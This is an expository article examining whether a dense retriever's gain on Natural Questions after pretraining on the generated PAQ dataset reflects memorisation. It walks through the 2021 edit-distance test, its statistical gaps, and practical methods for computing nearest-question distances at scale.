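# Testing a retriever for memorisation by edit distance to its nearest pretraining question

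## What the test is meant to decide

A retriever is a model that ranks the passages in a large collection by how likely they are to answer a question. Question-answering systems and AI agents use retrievers to find the text they work from, and developers compare retrievers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many developers train a retriever first on millions of questions written by another model, then on a smaller set from people. If the first round of training raises the benchmark score, the retriever may have become better at matching questions to passages in general. The millions of questions may also have included the benchmark's own questions, or near copies of them, so part of the score may reflect memorisation.

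Oğuz, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval*, tried to separate these explanations with a measurement. For each test question, they found the most similarly worded question in the pretraining set and counted the words in which the two differ. They then checked whether the questions that only the pretrained retriever got right were the ones with close matches, and concluded that memorisation could not explain the gain. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the retriever works, where its pretraining questions came from, and what it could have memorised.

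### From a question to a ranking

The retriever in that study is a bi-encoder, a design that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) had used for their Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. A bi-encoder has two encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a vector, or list of numbers. One encoder handles questions and the other handles passages. In DPR, both start as copies of the language model BERT and produce vectors of 768 numbers. The score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the dot product of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

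$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so a developer can encode the whole collection in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million 100-word passages from English Wikipedia. At search time, the system encodes only the question and retrieves the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector.

This design is attractive because it can match meaning across different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor Sala Baker, known for playing "the villain Sauron". Keyword search has trouble matching the two because the passage never mentions a bad guy, but a trained bi-encoder can place "bad guy" close to "villain". This ability complicates any test for memorisation, because a retriever that can match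 a question to a differently worded passage can presumably also match it to a differently worded question it has memorised.

Training works by comparison. Each example pairs a question with a gold passage $p^+$, one marked as containing the answer, and sets it against passages $p_1^-, \dots, p_n^-$ that count as wrong. The training procedure adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j} e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

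which is small when the gold passage far outscores the rest. Most of the wrong passages cost nothing to collect: in a batch of 128 questions, the gold passages of the other 127 serve as wrong answers for each one. Karpukhin and colleagues added a harder one per question, a passage that shares many of its words but lacks the answer. Each such step pulls a particular question and a particular passage together. If the question happens to match a test question, the step rehearses the very pairing that the benchmark will later score.

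### Pretraining, fine-tuning and Recall@20

Karpukhin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by training it directly on benchmark training questions. One of their benchmarks was Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia. NQ supplied 58,880 usable training questions and has 3,610 test questions.

Oğuz and colleagues added a pretraining stage before fine-tuning, with up to ten passes over a much larger set of question-passage pairs. This gives two retrievers to compare, a baseline retriever that was only fine-tuned and a pretrained retriever that went through the extra stage and then the same fine-tuning.

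Their measure is Recall@20, the share of test questions for which at least one correct passage is among the top 20. The name is slightly misleading because, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), recall traditionally means the fraction of all relevant passages that a system finds, and this measure is really top-20 accuracy. If five passages answer a question and the retriever finds one of them, traditional recall is 20%, but the question counts as a full success under Recall@20.

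This all-or-nothing scoring lets the test sort questions into groups. A question is gained if only the pretrained retriever succeeds on it, lost if only the baseline does, and still missed if both fail. The scoring is also crude, because a question counts as gained whether its passage climbs from rank 21 to rank 20 or from rank 5,000 to rank 1.

### Where the 65 million questions came from

The pretraining set was PAQ ("Probably Asked Questions"), a collection of 65 million question-answer pairs that Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) generated from Wikipedia with a chain of four models.

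A passage selector first scored all 21 million Wikipedia passages by how likely people were to ask about them, and passed the top 10 million to the next stage. It was trained to distinguish NQ passages that contain answers from random passages and from other passages in the same articles.

Lewis and colleagues then extracted answers in two ways and pooled the results. A model trained on NQ predicted eight likely answers per passage, and an off-the-shelf tool marked every named entity. A question generator then took each passage with one answer marked and generated questions with that answer, in some runs four per answer. Its training examples came from NQ and other question-answering benchmarks, including TriviaQA. By this point there were 279 million distinct questions.

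Many of the questions were bad, so the last model filtered them. A question-answering system trained on NQ answered each question by searching Wikipedia, with no indication of which passage the question came from. If its answer differed from the original, Lewis and colleagues threw the question out. This removes questions that make sense only beside their source passage. About 23% of the questions survived, including "who created the dutch comic strip panda" and the ungrammatical "when did the giant panda chi chi died". In a hand check of 50 questions, 82% captured the passage accurately and gave enough detail to locate the answer.

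So NQ's training data, not its test data, shaped every stage: which passages to ask about, what counts as an answer, how a question is worded, and which questions are kept. Nobody had to copy a test question for PAQ to contain one, because models fitted to NQ's training questions produced so many similar ones that some matched questions in the test set.

Lewis and colleagues built PAQ as a cache, so they intended it to overlap with test questions. They describe a large enough sample as "pre-empting and caching questions that humans may ask at test-time". Their system, RePAQ, finds stored questions that resemble the incoming one and returns the answer attached to the best match. It answered 47.7% of NQ questions correctly that way, without reading any passage. The overlap became a problem only when Oğuz and colleagues reused PAQ as pretraining data and measured the result on NQ.

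### The recipe is still in use

PAQ is old, but developers still train retrievers on generated questions, now with much stronger generators. In *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models*, IBM's Granite Embedding Team (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-120b write question-answer pairs in 18 languages, using passages from Wikipedia or from the collections behind MIRACL, a multilingual retrieval benchmark. A judge model then scored how human the questions seemed. The team also reports scores on MIRACL. Human-sounding questions about a benchmark's own passages seem quite likely to be worded much like some of its test questions, for much the same reasons as PAQ's were.

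The quantities have also grown. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about 150 million synthetic pairs in the first training stage, more than twice as many as PAQ contains, and reused about 12 million of the better ones in the second. Microsoft (2026) pretrained its Harrier models on more than 2 billion examples, combining collected text pairs with data generated by GPT-5, but does not give the synthetic share.

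*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) describes MTEB, the field's standard leaderboard, as largely dominated by models trained at least partly on synthetic data. Yet in the study's own experiments, synthetic data brought no statistically significant improvement on most MTEB tasks, and the benefits were concentrated in a few datasets. Resemblance between the training data and particular test sets is one of several possible causes of this pattern, and so is worth checking for.

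### The gain and its rival explanations

This table gives Recall@20 on the NQ test set for retrievers built on the same base model. The last row shows the gain that Oğuz and colleagues had to explain.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% |
| Body first selection | 37.0% | 75.7% |
| Inverse cloze task | 25.5% | 77.0% |
| PAQ | 78.1% | 81.6% |

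The two middle rows are older pretraining tasks that use ordinary sentences in place of questions. In the inverse cloze task, the model learns to match a sentence to the paragraph it came from. In body first selection, it learns to match a sentence to the opening paragraph of its article. After fine-tuning, the retriever scored slightly lower with either task than with no pretraining, even though they used 200 million pairs and PAQ used 65 million. Pretraining on PAQ raised the score from 78.4% to 81.6%.

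A gain of 3.2 percentage points on 3,610 questions is about 115 questions. This is a net figure, questions gained minus questions lost, so the number gained is at least that large and probably larger. Lewis and colleagues found that 9% of NQ test questions, or about 325, occur word for word in PAQ. That is nearly three times the net gain, so memorisation could explain all of it.

The score before fine-tuning is suspicious too. After pretraining on PAQ alone, the retriever reached 78.1%, almost as high as a baseline trained on NQ. Oğuz and colleagues say this is expected to an extent, because models trained on NQ generated PAQ and many NQ training questions may appear in it verbatim. Pretraining on PAQ therefore gave the retriever much of NQ's training signal indirectly, even if PAQ contained no NQ test questions. Describing the retriever as "never fine-tuned on NQ" understates its exposure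 to NQ.

The explanation that doesn't involve memorisation is that 65 million realistic questions are very good training data. Independent work supports the idea that generated questions teach something general. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, trained one model on generated queries about 10,000 web documents and another on real Bing queries about the same documents. On BEIR, a suite of retrieval benchmarks that mostly search other collections, the model trained on generated queries did slightly better, scoring 42.87 against 42.18 on a 100-point ranking score. Queries about 10,000 documents are very unlikely to include close matches for the test questions of all those benchmarks. Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, likewise found synthetic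 queries about as useful for training as human-written ones.

PAQ's filter kept only questions that an existing question-answering system could answer, so the retriever may also have gained some of that system's competence through the choice of examples, which fits neither explanation neatly. Oğuz and colleagues acknowledge this indirect reliance on another model, but they regard it as more general than copying that model's behaviour on a labelled dataset.

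More aggregate scores would not easily show whether a retriever gains from better practice or from memorisation. Oğuz and colleagues found, for instance, that pretraining on 1 million PAQ questions already helped on NQ and that larger samples helped more. Both explanations predict this result, since a larger sample gives the retriever better practice and also covers more of the test set.

The explanations differ in which questions the retriever should gain. If it is drawing on remembered questions, the gained questions should tend to have close neighbours in PAQ, whereas if it has become better at retrieval generally, it should also gain questions that resemble nothing in PAQ. Oğuz and colleagues measured closeness by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into another. They counted edits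 in whole words, so "when did the giant panda chi chi died" is at distance one from "when did the giant panda chi chi die". The nearest distance of a test question is its edit distance to the closest pretraining question found, which is zero for a verbatim copy.

### Three things a retriever could memorise

"Memorising PAQ" can mean several things, and edit distance detects some of them better than others. An example is the earlier question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, assuming that PAQ drew on the passage about Sala Baker.

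The retriever could memorise the question's wording. If PAQ contained "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings" exactly, the question encoder would already have processed the test question, perhaps ten times. Edit distance measures this case most directly. But familiar wording alone does not help, because a retriever has to return a passage.

Pretraining on PAQ trains the retriever to pick out the passage that a generated question came from, and remembering this link between question and passage is what helps on the test. The link can also help when the wording changes. Suppose PAQ had only "who is the villain in the lord of the rings films", paired with the same passage as the test question. A bi-encoder may well give the two questions nearly the same vector, and the remembered link would then help with the test question too. Yet their edit distance is four words, which is too large to suggest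 a copy when the questions are only ten or eleven words long.

The retriever could also memorise the passage itself. PAQ's 65 million questions came from at most 10 million passages, an average of at least six per passage, and training on each question adjusted the encoder that produces the passage's vector. Suppose the only PAQ question about our passage were "which actor played sauron". It differs from the test question and has a different answer, but training on it could still have moved the passage's vector so that the passage is easier to retrieve for other questions about Sauron. The baseline retriever never had that training, and a distance between questions cannot measure its effect.

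## The 2021 test and its result

Oğuz and colleagues started from an earlier finding by Lewis and colleagues that PAQ contains exact copies of NQ test questions. Three people worked on both studies. To test for memorisation, Oğuz and colleagues first checked the exact copies, then measured edit distance to extend the check to near copies.

### Exact copies

On the 325 or so copied questions, the pretrained retriever reached a Recall@20 of 95.5%, and an otherwise identical baseline reached 94.8%. This gap of 0.7 points is smaller than the overall gain of 3.2 points, but it should be larger if the overall gain came from remembering copied questions. The exact copies account for two or three questions ($0.007 \times 325 \approx 2.3$) of the net gain of about 115, or roughly 2%.

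The baseline already succeeded on about 308 of the 325 copied questions, which left at most 17 to gain. Even perfect recall of the copies would therefore have raised the overall score by less than half a point, although there were enough of them to explain the whole 3.2-point gain. The copies explain almost none of the gain, which would be slightly larger without them. On the other 3,285 questions, the baseline scores about 76.8% and the pretrained retriever about 80.2%. This assumes that the check used the same two retrievers as the 3.2-point comparison, which the paper does not confirm.

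Oğuz and colleagues say only that these questions are very easy for models, with or without pretraining. PAQ's filter is probably a large part of the reason the baseline did so well on them. The filter used Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that reads passages retrieved by DPR, and the baseline is itself a DPR retriever. A copy of a test question therefore survived only if a retriever similar to the baseline had helped to answer it. Lewis and colleagues report that the filtering system answered just 46.1% of NQ questions correctly, so it presumably removed copies of many harder ones.

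The check shows that exact copies contributed very little to the benchmark gain, but because of this selection it is much weaker evidence of how much the retriever memorised. The retriever could have memorised the passage for every copied question and gained almost nothing, because the baseline found most of those passages anyway. Its 15 or so failures on the copies don't show that it forgot them, either. Lewis and colleagues noticed that a PAQ question sometimes matches a test question but has a different answer, usually a more or less specific one. A retriever that remembered the passage for such a question could still fail on the benchmark.

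The baseline may also benefit from memorisation, through NQ's own training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, had annotators compare 1,000 NQ test questions with similar training questions. There were no exact duplicates, but 32.5% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" paraphrases the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". A question-answering system built on DPR correctly answered 69.4% of the test questions that had a paraphrase, but only 19.3% of those whose answers never occurred in training.

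Both retrievers that Oğuz and colleagues compared were fine-tuned on NQ, so both could draw on these near copies. The comparison therefore measures what memorising PAQ adds to whatever both retrievers memorised from NQ. PAQ's question generator was also trained on NQ's training questions, so a test question with a near copy in NQ's training set quite likely has one in PAQ. Both retrievers would tend to succeed on such a question, and its distance to PAQ would be short.

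### Distance to the nearest question

Exact copies are a small part of the overlap. Lewis and colleagues report that when RePAQ, which answers by looking up stored questions, got an NQ question right, the stored question was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time. RePAQ answered 47.7% of the questions correctly, so about 42% of the test set, or 1,500 questions, had a usable paraphrase in PAQ. Accounting for only the 325 exact copies leaves most of these questions unexamined.

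Oğuz and colleagues therefore measured how far each test question is from PAQ. They used RePAQ's question retriever to fetch the 100 PAQ questions most similar to the test question. This retriever resembles DPR, except that it compares questions with questions and needs only one encoder. Then they computed the edit distance from the test question to each of the 100 and kept the smallest. The shortlist reduces the number of comparisons from about 235 billion to 361,000.

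For example, Lewis and colleagues print the NQ question "who was the film chariots of fire about" with its top five matches, one of which is "who was the main character in chariots of fire". Turning the first question into the second takes four edits, which are replacing "film" with "main", inserting "character" and "in", and deleting "about". None of the other four matches is closer, so the nearest distance would be four if those five were the whole shortlist.

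Finally, Oğuz and colleagues sorted the test questions by which retrievers succeeded, and averaged the nearest distances within each group.

| Result at Recall@20 | Mean nearest distance, in words |
|---|---|
| Both retrievers succeed | 2.5 |
| Only one retriever succeeds (two groups) | 3.2 and 3.3 |
| Both retrievers fail | 3.1 |

The corner cell of the original two-by-two table names both retrievers without clearly assigning one to the rows and the other to the columns, so it is unclear which of the two middle values belongs to the gained questions. The order of the names suggests that the rows are the baseline, which would make the lost questions 3.2 and the gained questions 3.3, but this is a guess about the layout. The accompanying text gives 3.2 for both groups, presumably because of a rounding slip or a typing error. The difference of a tenth of a word doesn't affect the argument.

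The five NQ test questions that Lewis and colleagues give as random examples in the overlap study are each eight to ten words long, so three edits would change about a third of the question.

### The argument from the distances

The inference that Oğuz and colleagues draw is short, and it helps to separate its steps:

1. If the pretrained retriever improved by remembering PAQ questions, it improved mainly on test questions that closely resemble a PAQ question.
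2. The gained questions should then have short nearest distances.
3. Their mean distance is in fact 3.2 or 3.3 words, which is longer than the 2.5 words for questions on which both retrievers succeed.
4. So memorising PAQ does not explain the improvement, and pretraining must have improved retrieval in a more general way.

The baseline never saw PAQ, so it cannot have succeeded on the lost questions by remembering PAQ. These questions strengthen the argument because they show what to expect when two retrievers disagree for other reasons, such as different random choices in training. If memorisation explained the gained questions, they should be closer to PAQ on average than the lost ones, but the two averages are practically equal.

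This is decent evidence against the simple explanation that the pretrained retriever does better because it saw almost the same questions in pretraining, with only a word or two changed. The paper's claim here is suitably narrow, saying only that the improvement "cannot be explained by simply memorising PAQ".

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which is open to doubt because a bi-encoder can treat two very differently worded questions as nearly the same. Step 3 depends on which groups one compares, and the still-missed questions may be a fairer reference than the ones both retrievers already handle. The distances are also not enough to establish the second half of step 4, since the retriever could have gained from remembered passages even if remembered questions played no part. Oğuz and colleagues do, however, cite improvements on two other sets of benchmarks, MS MARCO and KILT, in support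 of the general explanation.

### Group sizes and spread

The paper gives four averages without the number of questions behind any of them. Some of this is recoverable. Suppose that the analysis used the retrievers from the 3.2-point comparison, which scored 78.4% and 81.6%. The baseline then succeeded on about 2,830 questions and the pretrained retriever on about 2,945. If $\ell$ is the number of lost questions, the other three groups follow:

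$$\text{both succeed} = 2830 - \ell, \qquad \text{gained} = 115 + \ell, \qquad \text{still missed} = 665 - \ell$$

One more count would therefore be enough to fill in the whole table. If 180 questions were lost, for example, 295 would be gained, 485 would still be missed and both would succeed on 2,650. The 180 is only an illustration, but the actual group sizes are needed to judge how precise the averages are. If the distances within a group had a standard deviation of two words, the average of 180 questions would have a standard error of about 0.15 words. The values 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 would then be indistinguishable from one another, but 2.5 would still be distinguishably lower.

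The same arithmetic shows that the two checks overlap. Neither retriever failed often on the 325 exact copies, so about 300 of them must be in the group on which both succeed. These copies are all at distance zero, and without them the group's average would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8 words. Exact copies, which the first check had already dealt with, therefore account for nearly half of the gap between this group and the gained questions. The remaining gap is about half a word.

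The paper doesn't report the spread of the distances either, and this omission is more serious because a cluster of near copies may not show in an average. Suppose 115 of the illustrative 295 gained questions, as many as the entire net gain, were one word away from a PAQ question. The average would still be 3.3 if the other 180 were about 4.8 words away. So the average for the gained questions doesn't by itself rule out that near copies supplied the whole net gain.

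That particular mixture seems unlikely, because the other 180 questions would have to be much further from PAQ than the lost questions, for no obvious reason. Random differences between the retrievers would more plausibly produce gained and lost questions of much the same kind. If 180 of the gained questions had the same average distance as the lost ones, the remaining 115 would average about 3.5 words, or 3.0 if the two middle values in the table are the other way round. This favours Oğuz and colleagues. But even with an average of 3.0, a third of those 115 questions could still be one-word variants if the rest averaged four words. Counting the questions at each distance in each group would have shown whether there was such a cluster.

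### Which retrievers, and which text

The paper calls the baseline "otherwise equal" but doesn't name the language model either retriever was built on. Oğuz and colleagues trained retrievers from five language models, and the improvement on NQ varies a great deal among them.

| Base model | Baseline Recall@20 | Pretrained Recall@20 | Difference in points | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
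| BERT-base | 78.3% | 83.7% | 5.4 | 195 |
| BERT-large | 80.2% | 84.4% | 4.2 | 152 |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.0% | 84.0% | 5.0 | 180 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.4 | 123 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge-v2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 0.6 | 22 |

The BERT-base difference is larger here than the 3.2 points reported elsewhere in the paper, apparently because this pretrained retriever also had a second round of training. That round used wrong passages that the first-round retriever had ranked highly. The 3.2-point comparison leaves out the second round, so it better fits the words "otherwise equal", and the memorisation analysis is probably based on it.

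The choice affects how much of the gain exact copies can explain. Two or three questions are about 1% of a gain of 195, but about a tenth of a gain of 22. With DeBERTa, the improvement is so small that there would be little reason to ask what pretraining contributed.

The paper also doesn't say how the text was prepared before the comparison. The PAQ questions that Lewis and colleagues print are in lower case and have no question marks. If the test questions had kept capitals or final question marks, a program comparing raw text would miss exact copies and count extra edits. How possessives were handled matters too, because "russia's" can be one word or two. An error that added the same amount to every distance would not change the differences between groups, so the omission is less of a problem for the argument than for anyone comparing the 2.5 or the 3.3 with results from another study.

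These details come from the version that Oğuz and colleagues posted in July 2021. They published the study a year later in the Findings of NAACL 2022, a computational linguistics venue, with the same abstract. The distances may differ in the published version, so anyone citing them from that version would need to check them there.

Rerunning the analysis should fill most of the gaps. The code release, Facebook Research's *dpr-scale*, lists downloadable PAQ-pretrained retrievers built on BERT-base and BERT-large. A researcher could fine-tune one of these and an ordinary BERT model on NQ in the same way, then record which of the 3,610 test questions each gets right. New training runs would not reproduce the original groups exactly, since some borderline questions would move between groups, but they would closely approximate the missing group sizes. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random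 seeds would show how many questions are gained and lost by chance alone.

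## Finding the closest question and counting the edits

A half-word gap between groups is sensitive to details such as whether a question mark counts as an edit or whether the search missed a closer question. Anyone repeating Oğuz and colleagues' test has to settle these details first.

### Filling in the table

Suppose the test question is "who played sauron" and a PAQ question is "which actor played sauron". The edit distance is two, because you can turn the first into the second by replacing "who" with "which" and inserting "actor". Comparing them position by position would give four edits, because the first three words all differ and the PAQ question has one more word.

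To find the cheapest set of edits, a program starts from the beginnings of the two questions. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of question $x$ and the first $j$ words of question $y$. The program works out each value from three earlier ones:

$$D_{i,j} = \min \begin{cases} D_{i-1,j} + 1 & \text{delete } x_i \\ D_{i,j-1} + 1 & \text{insert } y_j \\ D_{i-1,j-1} + [x_i \neq y_j] & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

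The bracket is 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they match. The starting values are $D_{i,0} = i$ and $D_{0,j} = j$, because removing $i$ words takes $i$ deletions and writing $j$ words from nothing takes $j$ insertions.

| | (nothing) | which | actor | played | sauron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **who** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **played** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
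| **sauron** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Turning "who" into "which actor" takes two edits, so the cell in the "who" row under "actor" holds a 2. In the cell where "played" meets "played", the words match, so the program copies the 2 diagonally without adding an edit. The same happens for "sauron", and the bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole questions. Comparing two ten-word questions takes only 100 cells besides the borders.

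With $P$ as the whole pretraining set, the nearest distance of a test question $q$ is

$$d_{\min}(q) = \min_{p \in P} d(q,p)$$

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It defines a text as a near-verbatim member of the training data if some training sequence lies within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Applied to questions, this definition gives the number in each group that have a PAQ neighbour within one edit, within two, and so on, which the 2021 averages don't show.

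### Words or characters

The same recurrence works on characters as well as words, but the choice of unit affects which changes count as small. Replacing "die" with "died" is one edit either way. Replacing "does" with "plays" takes one word edit but four character edits, and replacing "bad guy" with "villain" takes two word edits but seven character edits. Counting characters therefore gives comparatively small distances for spelling variants and different endings of the same word, and large ones for synonyms.

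That leniency is mostly useful for finding near copies, but it makes a changed date look trivial. "Who won the world cup in 1994" and the same question about 1998 have different answers, yet they differ in only one character out of 29, or one word out of seven.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) counted characters in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* for another reason. They studied language models, which process text as tokens, or fragments of words, and the same string can be split into tokens in more than one way. Comparing tokens could therefore count edits between identical texts. Splitting both questions at the spaces by the same rule avoids this problem, so words seem a sensible main unit for short questions. A character count is easy to add, and a question that differs from its neighbour by three words but only three characters is worth checking by hand.

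### Long and short questions

Three edits change half of a six-word question but only a fifth of a fifteen-word one. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, "when was the last time anyone was on the moon" and "when was the last year astronauts landed on the moon" each have ten words and differ in three of them, or 30% of the question.

Dividing the nearest distance by the number of words in the test question puts long and short questions on the same scale. Some programs divide by the length of the longer question instead, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. This can change which candidate is nearest, because the distance to a candidate longer than the test question is divided by a larger number.

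The choice matters for the 2021 result because longer questions offer more places to differ. If the questions that both retrievers got right (mean distance 2.5) averaged 7.5 words and the gained ones (about 3.3) averaged ten, both groups would differ from their nearest PAQ questions by about a third of their words, and the difference between the groups would disappear. Their lengths probably don't differ that much. But at that rate, a difference of one word in average length would account for about 0.3 words of distance, which is a large part of the gap. Oğuz and colleagues don't report question lengths, though adding them would take only a few lines of code.

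Scaling by length can also mislead, because texts that share a lot of boilerplate look alike. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a Levenshtein similarity score to look for overlap between its training data and a test set of computer code. One pair scored 80, the paper's threshold for a close match, although one function tests whether a word has an even number of letters and the other whether a container is empty. Most of the text in both is the same standard wording for returning true or false. Questions have boilerplate too, such as "who played the role of". It is therefore best to report raw counts for near copies, since they give the exact number of edits, and scaled distances when comparing groups.

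### Capitals, punctuation and articles

In raw text, "Who played Sauron?" is two word edits away from "who played sauron", so two thirds of the question counts as changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of language models that reproduce passages from books. Some outputs were clearly memorised to a human reader, but differences in punctuation and formatting put them over the study's limit of five edits. Lower-casing both questions and removing the punctuation avoids this problem at almost no risk.

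The case for deleting articles is less clear-cut. "The lord of the rings" and "lord of the rings" differ by one edit that doesn't change the meaning, which is a reason to delete "a", "an" and "the" everywhere. Question-answering researchers already do this when they compare answers. In questions, however, it occasionally damages a name. For example, "when did the who play woodstock" becomes "when did who play woodstock".

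A gentler option is to give unimportant words less weight instead of ignoring them. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program for searching very large text collections, multiplies the similarity between two phrases by $e^{-v/\gamma}$ for each inserted or deleted word, where $\gamma$ is a constant for a given query and $v$ is small for words that carry little information, such as "the" and "of". However, the result is no longer a count of edits and is harder to explain than a distance of 2.5 words. Running the plain count with and without articles is probably enough. If the ordering of the groups changes, the result is too fragile to rely on.

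### What the shortlist can miss

To avoid about 235 billion comparisons, Oğuz and colleagues measured the edit distance only to RePAQ's top 100 candidates for each question. Prashanth and colleagues used much the same design, first collecting texts whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction, and then looking for low edit distances among them. The advantage of a similarity cut-off over a fixed list of 100 is that the list grows when there are many close matches.

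RePAQ's retriever is trained to find stored questions whose answers help a model produce the correct answer, rather than questions with similar wording. Lewis and colleagues trained it this way because they had no labelled pairs of paraphrases. For each training question, the retriever fetched 100 stored questions with their answers, and a second model tried to produce the correct answer from each. Training then favoured the stored questions that helped. With the two moon questions above, the stored answer "1972" helps a model produce "December 1972", so training favours the match even though the answers are not identical.

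Lewis and colleagues report a failure that shows the mismatch. For the test question "what is the name of a group of llamas", RePAQ's top five matches all mention llamas, but none has the right answer. The closest in wording, "what is the scientific name for camels and llamas", is five edits away. If PAQ also contained "what is the name of a group of lions", that question would be one edit away, but training on answers would do little to make a retriever rank it above the many questions about llamas.

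Leaving out any question can only raise a minimum or leave it unchanged. If $C(q)$ is the shortlist for question $q$, then

$$\min_{p \in C(q)} d(q,p) \;\geq\; \min_{p \in P} d(q,p)$$

The reported distances are therefore upper bounds. A poor search can miss a near copy but cannot make a distant question look like one, so it tends to make memorisation look less likely than it is.

Some of the omissions are harmless. Having memorised the passage about lions doesn't help a retriever with the question about llamas, so leaving out the lion question arguably gives a better picture of what it could have memorised. The damaging omissions are similarly worded questions that also lead to the same passage. When a wider search finds a closer question, it is worth checking whether its answer or source passage matches too.

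Errors may also be larger in some groups than in others, because RePAQ and the retrievers under test are similar kinds of model, all trained on NQ, and may well struggle with the same questions. For 32% of the test questions, RePAQ did not find the correct answer among its top 50 matches, and the matches it did find were much less similar in wording than usual. Lewis and colleagues suspect that PAQ often contained no better match. RePAQ may also have ranked better matches too low. If that happened mostly on questions that the baseline failed, it would inflate the measured distances for the gained and still-missed questions but not for the easy ones. Comparing gained with lost questions is safer, since one of two similar retrievers failed on each of them.

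Popular subjects could have the opposite problem. PAQ often holds several paraphrases of one question, partly because the same fact appears on several Wikipedia pages. For a famous film, the top hundred questions may not include the closest wording, which could be at rank 150.

RePAQ's standard collection includes the NQ training questions as well as PAQ. Anyone who reuses it has to filter those out, or some of the nearest "PAQ" questions will come from NQ. RePAQ's fast index adds another approximation, because it follows links between neighbouring vectors instead of checking all 65 million. Lewis and colleagues found that this lowered the retriever's answer accuracy by only about 0.1%. But a good answer needs only one useful match near the top, so this small drop is only weak evidence that the closest wording is in the first hundred.

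### Measuring the search error

The easiest check is for exact copies, and it needs no retriever. After lower-casing the questions and stripping punctuation, a program can put all the PAQ questions in a lookup table and search it for each test question. A test question with no copy must be at least one edit from PAQ, so if its shortlist contains a question at distance one, that is the true minimum, while a shortlist minimum of two or more could still be too high.

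For those, it helps to add candidates from BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula, which scores questions by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. BM25 will miss some of the rewordings that RePAQ finds, but it should catch many near copies that RePAQ ranks too low. Merging the two lists and recomputing the minimum shows how often the first search missed a closer question. The averages should be compared group by group. If they fall by 0.05 words in every group, the original search was good enough. If they fall by 0.5 among the gained questions alone, that would overturn the 2021 argument.

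A researcher can also test the depth with little computation by finding the nearest distances among the top 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and checking whether the averages are still falling. If they fall noticeably between 100 and 1,000, then 100 was too few. If they stay level, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the retriever may rank a near copy at 50,000, which is deeper than is practical to search.

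Comparing a sample of test questions with all of PAQ is certain to find the closest PAQ question to each one. Two hundred questions take 13 billion comparisons, but a program can skip most of them by starting with the best distance from the shortlist and looking only for closer questions. Suppose a ten-word question already has a neighbour at distance three. Each insertion or deletion changes the length by one word, so a PAQ question with seven words or fewer, or with 13 or more, cannot be closer than three, and the program can skip it without computing the distance. Checking for shared words rules out even more questions. Two edits can remove or replace at most two of the ten words, so any closer question must still contain at least eight of them.

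If the full search finds a closer question for 20 of the 200, the error rate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. But a random sample would contain few of the gained questions, which matter most. It would be better to run the full search on all the gained questions, probably a few hundred, and on similar numbers from the other groups.

Sampling may no longer be necessary. Comparing two 50-character questions takes a table of 2,500 cells, so all 235 billion comparisons need nearly 600 trillion cells. Free string-comparison software can fill roughly 20 billion cells a second on one data-centre graphics processor when the texts are about 100 characters long. At that speed, the comparisons would take about eight hours, even without skipping anything. Very short texts probably run less efficiently, but counting edits in words makes the tables about 25 times smaller. Liu and colleagues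 compared all of their training snippets with all of their test snippets, roughly 340 million comparisons. PAQ needs about 700 times as many, but these can now run overnight, so there is little reason to rely on 100 candidates for a collection of this size.

### Searching trillions of words

Comparing each test question with every pretraining text becomes impractical when that text is a language model's training data. Many current retrievers start from language models, so a test question may have appeared in their training data before they were trained for retrieval. If the baseline and the pretrained retriever start from the same language model, this earlier exposure cannot easily explain the difference between their scores, but it can raise both.

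PAQ contains roughly 650 million words, and FineWeb-Edu, one public collection of training text, is about 2,000 times larger. Ordinary text also has no markers for where a question begins, so a program has to compare the test question with a stretch of text starting at every word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a search of this kind for just six sampled sequences and calls it "very costly".

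Most fast alternatives use a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The search engine infini-gram does this in about a hundredth of a second on FineWeb-Edu, but it finds only exact matches, so it misses a near copy that differs by even one word.

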